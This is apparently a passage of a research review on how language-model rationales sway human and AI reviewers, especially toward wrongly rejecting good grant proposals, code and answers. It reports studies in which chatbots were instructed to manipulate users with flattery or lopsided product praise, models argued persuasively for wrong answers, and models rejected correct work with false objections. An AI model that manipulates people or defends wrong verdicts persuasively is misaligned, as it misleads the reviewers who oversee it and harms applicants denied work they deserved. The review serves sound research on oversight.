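The researchers coded the model's text, and the published accounts give no figures for its effect on the consultants. They don't report how many consultants gave up a correct choice of brand, or whether those who received more persuasion were more likely to do so. The study also didn't compare the model with one that answered neutrally. Some of the coded tactics are hard to tell apart from a good answer, since a consultant who asks for evidence ought to get figures, and a model that has made a mistake ought to apologise. Hila Lifshitz, one of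 the researchers, told Walsh that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which goes well beyond this evidence.

Recommending one brand means turning down the others, so a better brand could lose investment if a model defends a poor choice well. The study shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. It also gives reviewers a reason not to treat a model's persistence as evidence that it is right. If the grant reviewer asks whether the soil-sensor trial lacks a comparison group, the model may give her three more paragraphs about wet years, but she would learn more by checking page eleven.

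### Is checking a model a separate skill?

The doctors who trusted CORA's citations and the clinicians who saw the highlighted bones had relevant knowledge but didn't use it to challenge the system's output. So perhaps noticing when a model is wrong takes a skill that professional training doesn't provide.

Requarth also points out that an expert can recognise that a particular suggestion is wrong without noticing that the model has changed her view of the whole problem. The grant reviewer might dismiss the objection about the comparison group but still read the rest of the proposal looking for design flaws, when she would otherwise have thought about what the sensor could do for farmers. Experts may also be bad at recognising what has influenced them. In one experiment Requarth cites, a manipulated asking price swayed estate agents with several years' experience as much as it swayed students.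 The students admitted it, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

People can learn to use models better without learning more about their field. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, a ten-minute tutorial improved the performance of radiology residents using a language model to interpret brain scans. Ten minutes is too short to have made them better radiologists. But one of the main changes was more specific instructions to the model, which help to get a good answer and may not help anyone reject a bad one.

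General knowledge of AI may not help either. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT on law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

Researchers could find out whether checking is a separate skill by measuring how accurate reviewers are alone and how often the same reviewers keep a right answer when a model argues against it. If the most accurate reviewers are also the most resistant, an organisation can rely on hiring people who know the field. If the two are only weakly related, it would have to test for resistance directly, by slipping false objections to good proposals into the reviewers' normal work. Chanda and colleagues recorded both kinds of data, but their 46 physicians faced wrong advice against a right answer only 48 times, about once each, which is far too few to score any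 individual.

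## Are the reasons models give for rejecting something sound?

How much checking a reviewer has to do depends on how often a model's objections are wrong. The claim that the soil-sensor trial has no comparison group is false. Other objections are true but give no grounds for rejection, such as a complaint that the applicants haven't budgeted for travel when the funder doesn't ask them to. An objection can also be true and serious without having influenced the model's verdict. Researchers have looked for all these problems, mostly in computer code and exam-style questions, where they can establish the right answer.

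### How often models reject correct code

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each design had a correct version and a faulty one, and simulations confirmed which was which. Most of the faults were mistakes that code-writing models had actually made. Each tested model received the specification and one version, and had to answer "correct" or "buggy" with a short reason, without running anything.

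| Model | Correct designs rejected | Faulty designs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| All 12 models | 23.8% | 4.3% |

Together, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, so they differed mainly in how much correct work they rejected. The best of the tested models rejected fewer than 2% of correct designs, and the test didn't include the strongest models now available. Better models can therefore greatly reduce this problem, though a higher price doesn't guarantee fewer wrong rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected six times as many correct designs as the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

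Mahmud also checked the reasons in all 1,309 cases where a model correctly called a faulty design buggy. Two models classified each reason, and a third settled their disagreements. In 94% of cases, the reason described the real defect. The classifying models marked 50 reasons as describing a defect that didn't exist, and a person who checked all 50 agreed on 48. Llama 3.3 70B produced about half of the bad or vague reasons. Without it, 97% of reasons described the real defect.

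That audit covered only faulty designs. When a model rejects a correct design, it has no real defect to name, so its objection is almost bound to be wrong. The chance that a reviewer is reading a true objection therefore depends on how much of the work is faulty. Suppose an engineering team sends 1,000 designs for review and 900 of them are correct. The rates above would then give these results:

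| Model | Designs rejected | Rejections that name a real defect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 112 | 96 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 146 | 99 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 357 | 92 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 627 | 90 | 14% |

When GPT-5.4 rejected a faulty design, it named the real defect 95% of the time. But if a team used it on mostly good work, about three-quarters of its objections would be wrong. A funder that tested a model's objections only on bad proposals would therefore overestimate how often they are right.

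A few of the 325 false rejections were reasonable. All 12 models rejected one supposedly correct design because it contradicted a table in its specification. They had read the table correctly, but the design had still passed its tests. However, most of the designs came from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training, so the models may do worse on new work.

### What the false objections look like

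For five of the models, Mahmud sorted 86 false rejections by cause. In 38 of them, the model got a technical point wrong, such as how many bits a number would occupy. In 30, it expected timing or reset behavior that the specification didn't require, and in 15 it objected to legal ways of writing the code. In the other three, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

One design multiplied two numbers by shifting one to the left. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with 98% confidence, on the grounds that the shifted result would lose everything beyond four bits. Verilog does truncate numbers in some contexts, but here it uses the width of the destination, eight bits, so nothing is lost. An engineer who only half remembers the rule might well find the objection convincing.

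Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, classified many more false objections, this time to short Python functions. Five models had written 4,190 explanations for rejecting functions that were correct:

| Objection | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that nobody stated | 14.1% |
| The code goes wrong at a boundary, for example by using "<" instead of "≤" | 13.2% |
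| The code breaks a requirement that the model had misread | 11.7% |
| Everything else, including speed and style | 12.8% |

The models often claimed a logic error without naming an input for which the function would fail. Such a claim is hard for a reviewer to check, as is a subjective "fail" at MIT Solve, because she doesn't know where to look. A claimed boundary error is easier to check because she can try the boundary value.

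An objection based on an unstated requirement may still describe the code accurately. For example, a function might crash when given an empty list, but that's no reason to reject it if the specification rules out empty lists. To catch this mistake, the reviewer has to check the objection against the specification as well as the code. Similarly, a grant reviewer who confirms that a proposal lacks a patient advisory board would still have to check whether the funding call requires one.

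Some correct rejections also came with misleading reasons. Jin and Chen compared models' explanations for rejecting faulty functions with the known faults. The explanations described the symptom correctly in 91–100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems, but identified the type of fault in only 38–75%. Describing the symptom correctly is easy, because "this returns the wrong output" is true of most bugs.

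### When asking for reasons changes the verdict

The earlier arithmetic assumed that adding a rationale doesn't change *f*, the share of correct candidates that the model recommends rejecting. That's true if an organisation only shows or hides text the model has already written, but it may not be if the organisation has to change the model's instructions to get the text.

Jin and Chen gave the five models the same functions with three different prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third for an explanation and a corrected version. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the models rejected these shares of the correct functions:

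| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted none of the faulty functions, compared with four when it gave only a verdict, but it rejected 120 correct functions instead of 43. On a larger set of problems, its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none, while its false rejections rose from 184 to 451.

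The pattern does not hold for every model. Asking for an explanation alone made Gemini and Mistral reject slightly fewer correct functions on HumanEval. The smaller differences may be unreliable. When Jin and Chen reused the longest prompt in a later experiment, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the correct functions, down from 34.1%, and Claude rejected 46.0%, up from 36.0%. The increases for GPT-4o and Llama are too large to be explained by that kind of variation.

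A request for an explanation affects the verdict even though the model gives the verdict first, possibly because of how the request is worded. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that the code probably had a fault. If so, a funder that tells its model to "explain any weaknesses" could get more recommendations to reject than one that asks only for a verdict.

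GPT-4o rejected more correct functions when it had to explain its verdicts, which could add to the effect of persuasion. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that reviewers override 60% of wrong rejections without explanations and 30% with them. With verdicts only, reviewers would reject 26.2% × 0.4, or about 10%, of the correct functions on the model's advice. With explanations, they would reject 58.5% × 0.7, or 41%. Even if the explanations persuaded nobody and reviewers still overrode 60% of wrong rejections, they would reject 23%, because the model rejected more of the functions.

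Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason. A second prompt asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before deciding. With the second prompt, GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptances rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Gemma 4 31B's false rejections fell from 38.6% to 15.8% with no increase in false acceptances. Results changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

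Mahmud tested each change separately on the three models that had improved most. Putting the reason before the verdict raised their accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step analysis after the verdict tripled the length of the answers but lowered accuracy by about one point. Together, the two changes put the analysis before the verdict, where it could affect the decision, and raised accuracy by 13 points.

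In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion. Some of this late reasoning was correct. For example, Gemma 4 approved a circuit that should have computed a function called XNOR, then wrote, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR. The implementation is buggy." The verdict alone would have misled a reviewer, who could have caught the mistake by reading the reason.

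Reviewers can also test an objection by trying the fix the model suggests. Jin and Chen ran both the original function and the model's corrected version. They overturned the rejection if both passed the tests and behaved identically, since the supposed fault had made no difference, or if the original passed and the "fix" failed. These checks cut the average rate of false rejections on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, while false acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model and set of problems. However, the tests included those supplied with each problem, which correct functions are supposed to pass. Teams with patchy tests should expect a smaller improvement, and grant reviewers have no equivalent tests to run.

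### Adding the missing fact

Even a true objection may not be what led the model to its verdict. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Archit Rastogi tested for this with edits like those in the film example mentioned earlier, which went as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B read a question and short profiles of six films. The question was which of two named films had the director who died later, and the model picked *Nootrukku Nooru*.
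2. When asked what it had ruled out, the model named *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death.
3. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving 2010 as the year of the director's death. It came from another film's profile, with the title changed, so it wasn't true. That didn't matter for the test, because the model had complained only that the information was missing.
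4. The model answered the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time it picked *The Hole in the Wall*.
5. As a control, Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of similar length to the same profile. Then each of the two sentences went into the profile of a film that the model hadn't mentioned. None of these changes affected the choice.

The stated reason evidently mattered in this case, but it was a poor one. A better objection would have been that *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question, which was still true after the edit.

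In about 32% of the specific complaints, the model objected that a profile lacked a fact it actually contained. This is the same kind of error as overlooking the staggered start on page eleven, except that these profiles were only a few sentences long. In 18.8% of the items that Rastogi tried to use, the option that the model had ruled out was the right answer. Only this second figure is a rate of false rejection, because a model can also give a false reason for rejecting a bad option.

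Asking for objections didn't seem to cause these mistakes. In a pilot with 40 questions and three models, accuracy was 68.4% when the models explained themselves freely and 68.2% when the prompt asked what they had ruled out. GPT-4o behaved differently in the code experiment, perhaps because the models in the pilot had to choose exactly one option, however many faults they found in the others.

Rastogi ran the full test three times. The table compares the effect of adding the missing fact to the option the model had named with the effect of adding the unrelated sentence. For each addition, it gives the number of items where only that addition made the model switch to that option. The odds ratio is the count for the missing fact divided by the count for the unrelated sentence.

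| Run | Switched only with the missing fact | Switched only with the unrelated sentence | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 (1.54 to 8.26) |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.67 (0.61 to 4.59) |
| First three models, six options | 32 | 15 | 2.13 (1.16 to 3.94) |

Only the first result remained significant after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. The second run may have been too small to detect the same effect. The odds ratio of 3.57 also makes the effect look larger than it was. In the first run, supplying the missing fact produced a net 18 extra switches among about 380 usable items, or about 5%. For most items, supplying the fact the model had asked for made no more difference than adding an irrelevant sentence.

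The clearest effect in the study came from where a sentence unrelated to the missing facts was placed. In the run with six options, the sentence was more likely to make the model switch if it went into the profile of the option the model had named than into that of an option it hadn't mentioned (36 items against 9). Rastogi suggests that the named option is usually the runner-up, so any disturbance can tip the choice towards it. Someone who repairs a proposal and sees the model change its verdict should therefore also try an irrelevant edit in the same place.

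All six models were small and open, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and four were related to one another. The results are weak evidence about the much larger models that a funder would probably use. Rastogi also excluded every item in which the rejected option was the right answer, so the test doesn't show whether the stated reasons mattered in false rejections.

If a model still rejects a proposal after the stated flaw is fixed, that flaw may still have counted, because the model may have had other reasons too. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied how 20 models explained refusals under fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the US had assets over the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but the family could have brought its assets under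 the limit, applied again and been refused because of the home. Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one correct reason for a refusal, 37% left out something else the applicant would have had to change.

Those refusals were all correct under the rules, so they aren't false rejections. But reviewers face the same difficulty in reverse. When the grant reviewer finds the comparison group on page eleven, she can dismiss one objection, but she still doesn't know whether the proposal is good or whether the model left out a better objection.

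### Can a reader tell a good reason from a bad one?

False reasons would do less harm if they looked false. Zhu and colleagues call the relevant property *error verifiability*, which is how well a rationale helps a reader tell correct model answers from wrong ones. To measure it, a rater judges whether an answer is correct, once from the question and answer alone and once with the model's rationale. The rater can be a person or another model. Each item goes into one of four cells, according to whether the answer was correct and how the rater judged it without the rationale:

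| Cell | Model's answer | Judgment without the rationale | Correct judgment with the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP (false positive) | Wrong | Accept | Now reject |
| TN (true negative) | Wrong | Reject | Still reject |
| FN (false negative) | Correct | Reject | Now accept |
| TP (true positive) | Correct | Accept | Still accept |

The score for each cell, *v*, is the share of its items that raters judge correctly once they have the rationale. The overall score is the plain average of the four:

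balanced score = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) ÷ 4

The average gives each cell equal weight because most answers from a good model are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors. That rater scores 0 in the first two cells and 1 in the last two, for a balanced score of 0.5.

The FN and TP cells cover the rejection of correct answers. If v_TP is 0.95, raters reject 5% of the correct answers they would have accepted without the rationale. If v_FN is 0.80, they still reject 20% of the correct answers they had rejected at first. In both cells the rationale is for the correct answer, so a low score means it supported that answer poorly. These cells don't measure the effect of a model's rationale against a correct answer.

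Each of the 19 students in the test described earlier judged eight maths answers in each condition. Their accuracy fell from 0.836 without rationales to 0.809 with them, a difference of about four judgments out of 152, which could easily be chance. The averages also combine correct and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the students rejected more correct answers when given rationales.

The other results come from three AI models acting as raters. They could reason briefly before judging an answer without its rationale, but had to judge immediately when the rationale was included. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it matched the students' judgments best, but some changes between the two judgments may be due to less reasoning rather than the rationale.

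More accurate models often produced less useful rationales. These are some of the results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | FP | TN | FN | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.962 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.779 | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.764 | 0.893 | 0.963 |
| Grok-4 | 0.927 | 0.627 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 0.942 | 0.997 |
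| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.959 | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.263 | 0.950 | 0.991 |

Nearly all of the decline occurred on wrong answers. Raters who had correctly rejected a wrong answer changed their minds after reading the model's rationale 74% of the time for DeepSeek-V3 and 24% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. For correct answers, the stronger models' rationales worked slightly better than the weaker models'.

The scores for wrong answers rest on very few mistakes. If DeepSeek-V3 answered each of the 200 problems once, it got about eight wrong. Those problems were probably unusually hard or had doubtful answer keys, so raters might have struggled with them whoever wrote the rationale. The pattern also has exceptions. On competition maths, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest balanced score of the seven models.

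Comparing versions of the same model avoids some of these problems. Developers often train a model first on example answers and then on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1 8B on GSM8K after each stage. The second stage raised its accuracy from 66% to 82% but made its wrong answers more convincing, as described earlier. Raters also gave up more of their correct rejections, with v_TN falling from 0.872 to 0.824. The scores for correct answers improved, with v_FN rising from 0.872 to 0.889 and v_TP from 0.955 to 0.977. Preference training didn't always lower the overall score, which rose from 0.755 to 0.779 on competition maths.

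The effect of more convincing rationales on false rejections depends on what the reviewer is judging. If it is the model's own answer, such as a suggested diagnosis, they should lead to fewer false rejections and more false acceptances. The losses on wrong answers would then be false acceptances, a different problem from the false rejection that lost the soil-sensor applicants their grant.

If the model's answer is "reject this proposal", a wrong answer is a recommendation to reject a good proposal. The TN cell then contains the reviewers who would have overridden the recommendation if they had seen it without a rationale. Those who change their minds after reading the rationale make persuaded false rejections, as defined at the start. The decline in the TN scores would then be a serious warning. But the study included no arguments against proposals, and an explanation of a maths answer may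 persuade people differently from a list of faults. The results make it plausible, but don't show, that better models write more convincing wrong rejections.

### Making errors easier to see

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote rationales without changing the answers. Numbered steps, more formal language and shorter text each lowered the balanced score on GSM8K for all three models tested. Making the least confident rationales sound less certain didn't help much, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, explanations of a kind that had scored highly for clarity and plausibility didn't improve AI judges' accuracy on any of five tasks.

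Two methods raised the score by adding information. In the first, *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares its answer with several alternative answers to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the rationale to point out the doubtful steps. On maths problems, this raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083, depending on the model and the problem set. It didn't reliably help with factual questions, and it lowered Tulu's score on one set of them by 0.069.

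For factual questions, *oracle-rephrase* breaks the rationale into separate claims and has a stronger model check each one. It then rewrites the text with a visible note beside any claim that is wrong or that the checker couldn't verify. The score rose by 0.026 to 0.086. The method requires a stronger model, though, and an organisation that has one might do better to ask it for the recommendation directly.

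Most of the gains came from raters catching more wrong answers. A funder would want this when the answer is a recommendation to reject, because a note such as "page eleven describes a staggered start" would expose the false objection. But warnings can also make people doubt something correct. When Llama 3.1 8B's rationales for competition maths went through reflect-and-rephrase, raters caught more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers (v_TP fell from 0.907 to 0.888 and v_FN from 0.729 to 0.679).

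## Which changes to a review process reduce wrongful rejections?

Researchers have tried several ways to stop people from following a model's mistakes, but have rarely tested these methods on wrongful rejections. Most experiments count how often people follow wrong advice, without separating advice to accept from advice to reject. A method can lower that count by making people follow all advice less often, including correct advice.

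Suppose a training course leads reviewers to override 50% of a model's wrong rejections instead of 30%, but also to overturn 5% of its correct acceptances instead of 2%. If the model wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 correct proposals, reviewers rescue 20 more of those but wrongly reject 27 more of the other 900.

| Measure | What researchers have measured | Tested on false rejections? |
|---|---|---|
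| Hiding the rationale | Rejections, including those of well-rated submissions | Yes, mainly in one experiment |
| Judging before seeing the model's output | How often people follow wrong advice | No |
| Warnings during the exchange | How often people follow steered suggestions | No |
| Short training about AI | Following wrong answers and ignoring right ones | Partly, for answers the model itself proposed |
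| A second model as checker | Rejection of correct and wrong answers | Yes, but with models as the reviewers |
| Audits of rejected candidates | Apparently nothing so far | No |
| Paying for accuracy | Accuracy with a model that was usually wrong | No |

### Should reviewers see the rationale at all?

At MIT Solve, screeners who didn't see GPT-4's reasons rejected fewer submissions, including fewer good ones according to the researchers' latest analysis. Hiding the text costs nothing to set up and is easy to reverse. But reasons to reject also help reviewers turn down bad candidates, so the choice depends on what each mistake costs. An organisation should show rationales for rejection if

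extra unsound candidates stopped × cost of a false acceptance > extra sound candidates rejected × cost of a false rejection

In this example, an insurer screens claims for fraud and a fund screens inventions. All figures are invented. As in the earlier example, rationales make reviewers reject another 3% of sound candidates and another 9% of unsound ones.

| | Fraud screening | Innovation screening |
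|---|---|---|
| Sound candidates | 9,800 honest claims | 200 good inventions |
| Unsound candidates | 200 fraudulent claims | 800 poor inventions |
| Extra sound candidates rejected | 294 | 6 |
| Extra unsound candidates stopped | 18 | 72 |
| Cost of each false rejection | €50 | €200,000 |
| Cost of each false acceptance | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| Loss from showing rationales | €14,700 | €1,200,000 |
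| Gain from showing rationales | €90,000 | €720,000 |
| Better choice | Show them | Hide them |

The insurer's false rejections cost little because honest customers complain, and someone then spends an hour correcting the mistake. The fund's rejected inventors usually cannot appeal, and a few of their inventions would have been worth a great deal. Comparing the number of errors instead of their cost would lead to the opposite recommendation in both cases, since rationales cause 294 errors to prevent 18 at the insurer but cause only 6 to prevent 72 at the fund.

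Both answers could change with the costs. The insurer should hide the rationales if a wrongly refused claim costs more than about €306, which could easily happen once it counts the harm to a customer who can't pay the rent while waiting. The fund should show them if a good invention is worth less than €120,000. Both organisations would also have to measure the 3% and the 9% in their own trials, because those effects depend on the model, the reviewers and how hard the objections are to check.

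Instead of showing reviewers all of the model's reasons or none, a funder could show only the reasons for acceptances, or hold back the reasons for a rejection until the reviewer has formed her own view. It could also change the text by adding the case for the proposal, giving probabilities or marking doubtful claims, but experiments with these changes have had mixed results.

The model could also point to evidence instead of arguing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and resist the wrong ones. This approach suits an objection to something in the proposal, such as a budget line, but not the claim that the soil-sensor trial lacks a comparison group, because the model can't cite a page for something that is missing. Real sources can also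 mislead people, as they misled the dermatology physicians who gave up right answers after checking CORA's citations.

### Judging before seeing the model's verdict

In a judgment-first review, the reviewer reads the proposal and records a decision before she sees the model's output. She may then change her mind. In the sensor case, she would have read page eleven before seeing the model's claim that there was no comparison group.

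Psychologists call such steps *cognitive forcing*, because they make people think before they can accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues did the best-known early work on cognitive forcing with AI advice in *To trust or to think* (2021). Reviewing this research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least when people make one self-contained decision at a time. But they also cite an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

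These results concern reliance on wrong advice in general. For false rejections, the main certain benefit is a record of the reviewer's verdicts before and after seeing the model's output. If the verdict changes from "accept" to "reject", the funder can see that the reviewer may have rejected the proposal because of the model's output and send it to someone else.

It is less clear whether recording an opinion helps a reviewer keep it. The medical grant reviewers who saw other people's scores and the physicians who used CORA all gave their own answers first, and some still abandoned them. Those studies had no group that saw the advice before forming an opinion, so people might have done even worse without answering first.

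Asking reviewers for a first judgment adds reading time. If each one takes 20 minutes, 2,000 applications take about 670 hours, and the funder saves little by using a model. To reduce the reading, it could ask for first judgments only on proposals that the model rejected, but reviewers would soon notice and infer the verdict from the request. Mixing in proposals that the model approved would hide the verdict better but require more reading.

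Some data-labelling teams already work this way. For *WhoSaidIt*, a dataset built at the language-learning company Duolingo, one trained annotator per language labelled every sentence before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then audited random items and reviewed some of the disagreements with the model. If a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it. The model had some indirect influence, because the team had used GPT-4o to help refine the labelling guidelines. The team didn't compare this procedure with one in which annotators saw the model's answers first.

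The rule for unclear cases may be worth copying. A funder could let a reviewer switch from "accept" to "reject" after reading a rationale only if she can show where in the proposal the flaw is. That should keep reviewers from rejecting a proposal over a vague objection that sounds reasonable. It would also protect some bad proposals whose flaws are hard to locate.

### Warnings while people talk to a model

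A warning takes less of the reviewer's time than a separate first judgment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built an animated dog that runs in the browser and barks when a separate model detects manipulation in a chatbot's reply. They randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30, and all of them used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. For ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, a claim to have human memories or lopsided praise for one product.

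| Group | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning lowered compliance by a statistically significant amount. In one choice between two hotels, the chatbot praised the one with worse ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without a warning chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning.

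The researchers had expected the forced reply to work best because it makes people reflect, but that group didn't differ significantly from the group without warnings. It didn't differ significantly from the dismissable-warning group either, so the results don't show that forcing a reply does harm. The interruptions may have annoyed people, or the groups may have been too small to show a modest benefit.

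Warnings didn't seem to work by making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, with no detectable difference between groups.

The compliance rate covers only steered suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made people less likely to follow good advice. In each of the two groups that saw warnings, the monitor gave about four alerts per person on replies that had no scripted manipulation. False alarms like these could make a reviewer distrust a sound recommendation to accept.

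A monitor of this kind would probably also miss the objection to the soil-sensor proposal. "All forty farms receive the sensor" contains no flattery and doesn't promote a brand, but the claim that follows is false. To warn the reviewer, the monitor would have to check the proposal, which is much harder than recognising a manipulative tone.

### Training and calls for scepticism

If warnings are too narrow, a funder might try to make its reviewers more critical in general. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of final-year high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text didn't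 significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

That side effect is a form of false rejection, since the students turned down correct answers that the model endorsed (*r* in the earlier formula). But the students weren't reading a case against anyone's work, so the experiment doesn't show how training affects people's responses to arguments for rejection.

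Telling people to be sceptical has not worked well. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to lower it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre that ran the project.

Other kinds of training may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A short text can do little more than warn people that models make mistakes, while a longer course would leave time for practice. Reviewers could practise on proposals like the ones they review, checking both false objections to good proposals and true objections to bad ones. A course with only false objections would probably teach them to dismiss every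 objection.

### A second model as checker

A funder could also have another model check each recommendation before a reviewer sees it. This is quick and cheap, but a persuasive rationale can mislead models too.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that a model's explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. The researchers told several models to argue for wrong answers to common-sense questions and to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On the common-sense questions, GPT-4's explanations raised online workers' ratings of how convincing the wrong answers were from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5. Explanations from Claude and GPT-3.5 raised the ratings by only 0.06 and 0.10. The workers' ratings before any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 for what seem to have been the same answers,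 so differences between groups of raters were larger than most of the effects. Two of the three models used as raters also rated the wrong answers as more convincing with explanations. The researchers didn't test explanations of correct answers, so their results concern false acceptances.

The October 2026 paper *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* covers both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about medical scans, charts and other images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. An ordinary explanation lowered the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%, and it also lowered the rate for correct answers. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect as plain ones, and explanations with more persuasive rhetoric misled the judges no more than those with less.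 These results suggest that filtering out rhetoric wouldn't achieve much, although Ajwani and colleagues had suggested defending against a short list of persuasive tricks.

The researchers then tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten of the judges:

| What the judges received | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 22.5% | 40.2% |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 11.3% | 24.4% |
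| The same, told to be conservative about accepting | 14.3% | 30.4% |
| The same, told to work out their own answer first | 13.3% | 27.5% |

Both instructions helped the judges catch more wrong answers, but the judges still missed more than they did without an explanation. Both instructions also increased false rejections. Judges told to be conservative rejected 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than judges who saw the same explanations without the extra sentence. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from 9.8% to 24.8%. The paper describes the results for correct answers as an improvement because it compares them with the results for judges who saw no explanation. Three other instructions, such as a warning that the explanation might bias the judge, hardly changed the averages.

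The instruction to answer first may not have had a fair test, because the prompt also told the judges to output only a letter and the researchers had set the models' reasoning to its lowest level, leaving little room to work anything out. But in a separate test, six open models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers. Stronger models may be more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected wrong answers slightly more often when they came with explanations, though it wasn't among the ten judges given the extra instructions.

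For a funder, the effect of telling a checker to "be conservative" depends on what it is judging. A checker judging proposals will turn down more good ones, whereas one judging recommendations to reject will send more of those back, which should protect good proposals. An instruction that only says "be strict" doesn't specify whether to be strict about proposals or about recommendations to reject them. The judges in the October paper assessed answers to questions, so the wording that would protect proposals still needs to be tested.

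It would also make sense to hide the first model's rationale from the checker, then compare the two verdicts. But even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two models is not strong evidence that a rejection is right.

A model can also help a person check its claims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to each answer 48 hard questions on law, surgery and translation from an artificial language over several weeks. The freelancers first estimated the probability of each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and researched it online. Half also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check whether its argument was accurate.

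The research questions gave no overall advantage. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when they were wrong. Recording an opinion first and having time to check evidently didn't protect them, perhaps because they knew little about the subjects and expected the model to be right. The researchers note that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as multi-round debates.

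### Auditing the rejections

An organisation can't tell whether any of these measures works unless it can count its wrongful rejections, and its ordinary records don't show them. Audits would reveal them. Audits might also reduce wrongful rejections by keeping reviewers alert or exposing a bad process, but this seems to be untested.

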